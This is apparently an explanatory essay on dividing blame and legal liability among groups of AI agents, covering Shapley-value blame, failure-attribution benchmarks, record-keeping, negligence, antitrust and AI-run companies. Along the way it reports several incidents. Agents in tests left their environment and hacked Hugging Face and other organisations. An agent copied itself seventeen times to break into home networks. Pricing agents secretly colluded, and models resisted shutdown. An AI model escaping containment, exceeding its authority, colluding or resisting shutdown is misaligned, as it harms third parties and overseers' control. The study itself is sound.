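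Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore begin with the group. They apply the same formula to what its members could have achieved by coordinating, and include the cost of coordination. If the fishermen have no common language, coordinating may be so hard that the group bears almost no blame. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, the group bears a lot of blame.

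They then divide the group's blame using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. If the agents joined the group one at a time, each arrival would add some amount to the group's blame. An agent's share is the average of the amount it adds over every possible order of arrival.

Suppose two robots can stop a fire from spreading by closing a heavy door, but closing it takes both of them and neither pushes. Each robot alone has a blame of 0. If coordinating takes no effort and is certain to work, the pair has a blame of 1.

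| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If coordinating had an extra cost of 40, with K at 100, the pair's blame would be 0.6 and each robot's share 0.3.

Friedenberg and Halpern choose this method because it is the only one that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. If an agent adds at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first situation as in the second.

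The election shows how this differs from causal responsibility. If the votes are known and changing one has no cost, each voter's Shapley share is 1/11 in the 11–0 vote, and each majority voter's is 1/6 in the 6–5 vote. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 1/6 and 1. It is better for showing how close someone came to being decisive, while the Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed total, such as a bill.

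A member's share also depends on whose beliefs the calculation uses. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, five of seven committee members vote against a bill that everyone wants to pass. Based on the beliefs of one of the five, the group's blame is 0.390 and that member's share is 0.073. If that member had thought lobbying colleagues would be less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, but the member's share would rise to 0.079 because changing their own vote would matter more.

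The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility can't always be divided. A stew's flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, and no ingredient contributes a definite share of it. Cooper would presumably reject the condition that the shares must add up to the whole. The predictor-and-pusher pair is a plausible AI example of indivisible responsibility, since both parts work as designed and the fault lies in how they are connected.

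Splitting one agent's job between copies can also change another agent's share. Suppose two copies of B divide its job at the fire door, and the door won't close unless A and both copies push. Each now gets 1/3, so A's share has fallen from 1/2 although nothing about A has changed. In the home network that Arbel and colleagues imagine, an investigator would have to decide whether there was one agent or eighteen before dividing responsibility. The method also allows each agent only one action, whereas a language-model agent may take thousands.

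### When no member is responsible

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call a group outcome a "responsibility void" when no individual is morally responsible for it. On their account, someone is responsible only if they acted as an agent, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. A fisherman who overfished isn't excused because the fish would have died anyway, since he could have stayed ashore. There is still a void if every member fails at least one condition, for example because nobody had a reasonable alternative.

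AI agents may create such gaps more often than people do, because they may not be capable of moral responsibility even if investigators trace every step of a harm. Fourie observed in August 2026 that nobody had attributed the unauthorised actions in recent OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List proposes that AI systems, like corporations, could themselves be responsible under certain conditions. List and Pettit had already argued that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. The argument is strongest where voting on premises commits a group to a harmful decision that every member opposes. Each member can then truthfully say that the decision was the group's and not their own. In the interview with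 Franklin and Rachman, List asks whether we should treat such a harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find a way to close the gap in responsibility.

Opponents of collective responsibility think that the group is the wrong thing to blame. Fourie cites H. D. Lewis, who argued after the Second World War that respect for individual dignity means accepting that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Virginia Held took a middle position, arguing that a group with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, while a random collection of people can be responsible only in some cases, such as when they fail to take an obviously needed action or to organise themselves so that they can decide. The Hugging Face attackers had no agreed decision procedure, so Held's view gives less support for blaming them as a group than for blaming a company.

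The more practical objection is that blaming the group lets its designers and owners escape responsibility. Whether it does depends on whom we include in the calculation. Suppose a developer could also have closed the fire door alone, by remote control, without sacrificing anything. The Shapley value then gives the developer 2/3 and each robot 1/6. If we leave the developer out, each robot gets 1/2 again. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the developer bears 1 and each robot still bears 1/2, so holding the robots responsible does not reduce the developer's responsibility. List's own proposal does not simply excuse the humans either, since it would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are built to function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability.

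It is hard to say what blaming an artificial group would achieve. List points out that we can strip a corporation of its assets, but leaves open how to sanction an AI system. A team of language-model agents has no money unless someone gives it some, and there is little reason to think it suffers when we shut it down. Punishment could deter the team only if it took the threat into account when choosing its actions. An experimenter could test this by varying the threatened penalty and checking whether the group's behaviour changes. However, a group that disbands when its task ends cannot be penalised afterwards. A developer can reform the group by rewriting its instructions or changing how its members are connected. Blaming the group could therefore help the developer identify what to repair, but the developer or owner would still have to make the repair and compensate the victims.

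### Finding the agent that caused a failure

All these measures require knowing what each agent did and what would have happened otherwise. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can work this out from logs. Its Who&When dataset has 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. Three experts marked the "decisive error" in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

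OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it saw the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it went through the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

Results improved considerably in 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread between steps before assigning blame. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic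 Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the logs to newer models without using either method.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Who&When. The hand-built logs all come from one carefully designed team, and the others come from teams that an algorithm assembled.

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
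| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Zheng and colleagues | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5, had the highest step score on the hand-built logs, at 39.3%. But Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 such logs, in which case it beat Opus 5 by a single log. Guo and colleagues found the right step in 80.9% of another set of runs, in which researchers had planted the error. Reading the whole log at once already scored 78.7% on those runs, so planted errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones.

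A model's internal activations may also contain information that is missing from its answers. Qwen 7B, a small open model, identified the right step in at most 14.3% of the generated logs, while a simple classifier using its activations identified it in 47.6%. However, the classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled failures.

Even perfect scores would show only that a method matches the experts' judgments under a particular definition of fault. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, approves it. Correcting either step would make the run succeed, so Who&When attributes the failure to the earlier step and the agent that invented the fact. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution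 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead combines several annotations of each failure.

Looking for one decisive error also works badly when agents fail together. In the fire-door case, suppose A's turn to push came just before B's. If correcting A's step would have led B to push too, A gets all the blame. If B would still have done nothing, neither step is decisive and neither agent is blamed. The Shapley value avoids both results. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a framework by Ma and colleagues that uses it to divide responsibility for a failure among language-model agents.

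For now, these methods are more useful to developers than to anyone judging a particular case. Across all the hand-built logs, each of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often, and a developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve first. But the methods pick the wrong step in about half of failures or more, so they are a poor basis for blaming an agent for a particular harm.

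### What the records must contain

Better records help almost as much as better methods. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records, which cover:

- the task and each agent's instructions, tools and role;
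- everything each agent received before it acted, and what it produced;
- the inputs and outputs of every tool call;
- the team's code, so that investigators can run it again.

With all the written records, the best method tested found the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Step accuracy fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the instructions and design documents were also removed. Rerunning the team from suspicious steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

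Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They say investigators should restore a saved state from the middle of the run, change only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and let the agent continue. Investigators must also check that the restored copy behaves like the original. In a test with 24 saved states and simulated tool failures, copies of each state always agreed with one another, but up to 20 of the 24 states played out differently from the original run. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator that decided when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. Exact replay may still be impossible for models that run on a company's servers.

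These records would help establish causes. To judge blame as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it, investigators would also need to know which other actions were open to each agent and what drawbacks those actions had. The records must also show which copy acted. During the Hugging Face attack, agents mistook one another's identities until some began signing their messages.

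## Legal liability for what AI agents do together

A language-model agent owns no property and cannot be sued. Even when investigators know which copy of a model did what, a victim seeking damages therefore has to connect the agents' actions to a person or a company. Most of the legal rules for doing so assume either a single wrongdoer or several who agreed to act together.

### Deciding how many AIs there were

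In the home-network case, an agent started seventeen copies of itself. Arbel and colleagues discuss three ways to count the AIs involved. If the unit is the model, all eighteen count as one AI, along with every other conversation people are having with the same model. If the unit is the running copy, there are eighteen, and any of them may stop existing long before anyone discovers the harm. The third unit is a bundle of goals, which might cover one copy, all eighteen, or some of them together with agents built on other companies' models. Arbel and colleagues favour this one because a penalty changes behaviour only if it reaches whatever is pursuing the goal.

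The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna may even confess so that Betty can carry on, and the law has to penalise both.

Copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins. A copy that works to please its user may not mind which copy does so, or it may want to do so itself. Two copies with different instructions, one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, might cooperate or compete for the same budget. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when a message told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models care whether other copies survive, but the message also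 warned the models that they would never run again, so they may just have reacted to the stronger wording.

Liability does not always depend on how many agents were involved. In August 2026, several US states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part. Their letter refers to "OpenAI's agent" in the singular (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Since OpenAI ran all the agents, the states needed only what Arbel and colleagues call *thin identity*, a link from each action to the person or company behind it. *Thick identity* means sorting the AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this too, because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. Similarly, the law holds a violent shop worker liable as well as the shop, because the worker can prevent the violence far more easily than the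 shop can.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A public register would list its owners.

A cryptographic key would control the A-corp. The owner would give the key to a managing AI, which could issue limited tokens to others. One copy's token might let it read network settings, and another's might let it spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the token before dealing with an agent. Anything an agent did with a valid token would legally count as the A-corp's act, so the company couldn't argue in its defense that a rogue copy had exceeded its instructions. Investigators could trace a token back to the key and the owner without deciding whether two copies were the same agent.

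Thick identity is supposed to emerge from an A-corp's need for money. An AI manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals may lose the A-corp's assets, including those that pay for the manager's own computing. Careful managers will therefore share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps with careless managers will go bankrupt. The surviving A-corps should then behave like single agents and respond to fines.

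The A-corp proposal is weak where agents can act without a token. In the home-network case, the agents got in with default passwords, and the routers would not have required a certificate. The Hugging Face attackers used stolen credentials. The A-corp's signature would be missing from the acts that a court most needs to trace, unless the companies that supply computing power refused to run unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues accept that the law may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory. Bankruptcy is also a slow way to remove badly run companies, which could do a lot of harm first.

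### Negligence, defective products and employers

Until legislators create something like the A-corp, victims have to rely on existing law, of which negligence is the most flexible part. A developer or user is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. This test is hard to apply to groups of agents because they can cause harm by a route that nobody predicted. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the route was new or obscure. US courts already tend to ask whether someone could foresee the general kind of harm, rather than its exact path. By that standard, a company that tells agents to hack can foresee that they may hack the wrong target, even if it could not have predicted an improvised message board.

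By contrast, a home-network user who accepts an offer to speed up their internet connection has little reason to expect a break-in, and every developer involved may have taken reasonable care with its own model. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the emerging rules on AI agents assume a single agent, whereas companies already sell systems in which one agent divides a request among specialised agents from other companies. If one agent passes on an ambiguous request and another reads it in an unusual way, each developer can argue that its own agent worked properly.

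Under product liability, the victim often doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that a product was defective. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, while US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Liability is harder to assign when products act in combination. If different manufacturers made the robot that predicts and the robot that pushes, and neither robot is defective, the natural defendant is whoever connected them. But language-model agents can choose which other agents to work with while they run, and then nobody has designed the combination.

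Agency law makes people answer for those who act on their behalf. An employer, for example, is generally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. Strictly, an AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because the American Law Institute's standard restatement of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A court could still apply the employer rule by analogy, but it would have to decide what the agents' job included. KQED reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. OpenAI could therefore argue that the attack was unauthorised and outside the scope of the agents' job. The likely reply is that the agents were still pursuing the score OpenAI had set them, and an employee's act usually falls outside the scope of the job only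 if it serves none of the employer's purposes.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a US bill called the AI AGENT Act would require documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user, and records of what the agent did. This would at least make the scope of an agent's authority easier to prove, but a court might still have to decide whether permission for one agent extends to the agents it recruits.

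Corporate liability suits swarms better in one respect, because a company can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if nobody can identify the employee. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court also let a jury add together what different employees knew, which could matter if each of several agents had only part of the information needed to recognise a danger. But AI agents are not employees, and some offences require intent, and perhaps nobody at the company had it.

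### Prices that rise without an agreement

Conspiracy law deals directly with groups. Under the US rule from *Pinkerton v. United States*, someone who joins a conspiracy can be convicted of crimes that the others commit to further it. The main US law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. In 1984 the Supreme Court described such an agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which is close to a joint intention. Sellers that merely watch and follow one another's prices do not break this law.

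Prices can stay high without any such commitment. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £6, to ten customers a day. At £10, each shop sells five and makes £20. If one shop cuts its price to £9, it sells all ten and makes £30 that day. The other matches the cut the next day, and both then make £15. The first shop has gained £10 once and loses £5 every day afterwards, so by the third day of matching it is worse off. If software matches the cut within minutes, the first shop gains almost nothing from it.

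*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues found that simple algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions altered how far prices rose.

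Anthropic's pricing agents, which agreed on minimum prices through a private channel, are an easier case. Their messages look like an agreement, and a court could attribute them to the sellers much as it would a sales manager's emails, though it might hesitate if no human at either firm knew about them. When the agents had only a public price list, they still matched prices to the penny, but there were no messages to use as evidence. The number of owners also matters, because US antitrust law treats a company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single actor. Two pricing agents working for one firm therefore can't form an illegal cartel, however explicitly they agree.

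Recent law has focused on software that competitors share. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, because the licences alone did not restrain competition. Two months later, California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software. California's, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes lawsuits under the state's antitrust law easier to start, because plaintiffs need not first present facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law restricts landlords' use of rent recommendations from software that pools data from several landlords.

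In November 2025, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement of its lawsuit against RealPage, which sells software that landlords use to set rents. The software could no longer use competitors' current private data to set rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Greystar, a very large landlord that used the software, had agreed to settle in August.

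These measures work because regulators can regulate a supplier and cut off a flow of data. They would do little about the two kettle shops if each shop had its own agent and read prices on the other's website. In that case, regulators could look at what each owner knew. If a firm tests two versions of an instruction, finds that one leads to higher prices across the market, and keeps that version, it has chosen those higher prices even though it has no agreement with anyone.

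### The Hugging Face cases and new bills

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta argues the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published investigations and strengthened safeguards.

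Both claims concern OpenAI's own conduct. If the court accepts them, it need not decide how many agents there were, whether they had a joint intention, or which of them broke in. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August that similarly concerns the company's oversight and safeguards.

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. So far the Commission has only asked both companies for information, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%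 of yearly sales but exempts research. The companies could cite that exemption because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

In the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news outlet Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A developer could no longer defend itself simply by saying that it never intended what its agents did. The draft is not law. If it passed, and several developers' agents caused a harm together, someone would still have to decide how to divide liability among the developers.

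### Should a group of AIs be a legal person?

In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a bill that would let AIs run companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In July, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that such a company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall'AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) describes the companies as having limited liability. Both could be right if the bill limits investors' liability but not the promoter's. The bill had not become law by late September. Experts interviewed for EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that it would turn the country into a "laboratory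 of artificial impunity".

The case for legal personhood is practical. A company gives victims one defendant with its own assets, even if every AI inside it has since disappeared. It also has something courts can take away, which gives them a way to influence AIs that no human supervises closely. Companies don't have to be conscious or matter morally to be legal persons, and Arbel and colleagues stress that the AIs don't have to either.

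Opponents fear that people would use the new legal person to avoid liability. A bioethicist writing for Undark (2026) warns that personhood for machines could shift responsibility away from humans, and notes that US states are drafting laws to prohibit such personhood. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, which LoPucki expects to be useful mostly for crime.

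The objection is strongest against companies with little money. If an A-corp with $50,000 causes $2 million of damage, its victims can recover at most 2.5% of their losses from it, and a larger fine would not deter it any more. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, partly to encourage people to use the structure. They reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners remain liable for harm they ordered or caused by their own negligence. Compulsory insurance or a human guarantor, like Argentina's promoter, would protect victims more reliably than a lawsuit against the owner.

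Legal personhood would also cover only the groups that somebody registers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a group within days, without their developer's knowledge, so nobody would have registered it. In a case like that, either the developer is liable or nobody is.

### Agents with different owners

OpenAI at least owned all of the attackers, whereas Baronchelli considers agents that belong to different people and bargain with one another. The argument starts from Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor, who does something on another's behalf, and an author, who authorises the act and is bound by it. If someone authorises an agent to book a hotel room, the booking binds them. But when thousands of agents bargain, they also settle on going rates and standard terms that have no author, even though each bargain has one.

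People may not notice that they have grounds for a complaint. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a week-long market in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker model, who couldn't see what price a better agent would have got them, rated their deals as almost equally fair.

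Baronchelli judges any governance arrangement by whether someone harmed by a collective outcome can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. Hobbes would have appointed a single sovereign, but Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will govern their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If booking agents on five sites drifted towards a high price, a traveller could complain to all five, and each could truthfully reply that it controls only its own agents. Baronchelli would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets.

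Stock exchanges have such authority. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading made US share prices plunge, though they largely recovered within about half an hour. The exchanges then cancelled the trades furthest from the earlier prices. Because they had the power to cancel trades themselves, they did not have to prove that the programs had conspired or find out whose program was to blame.
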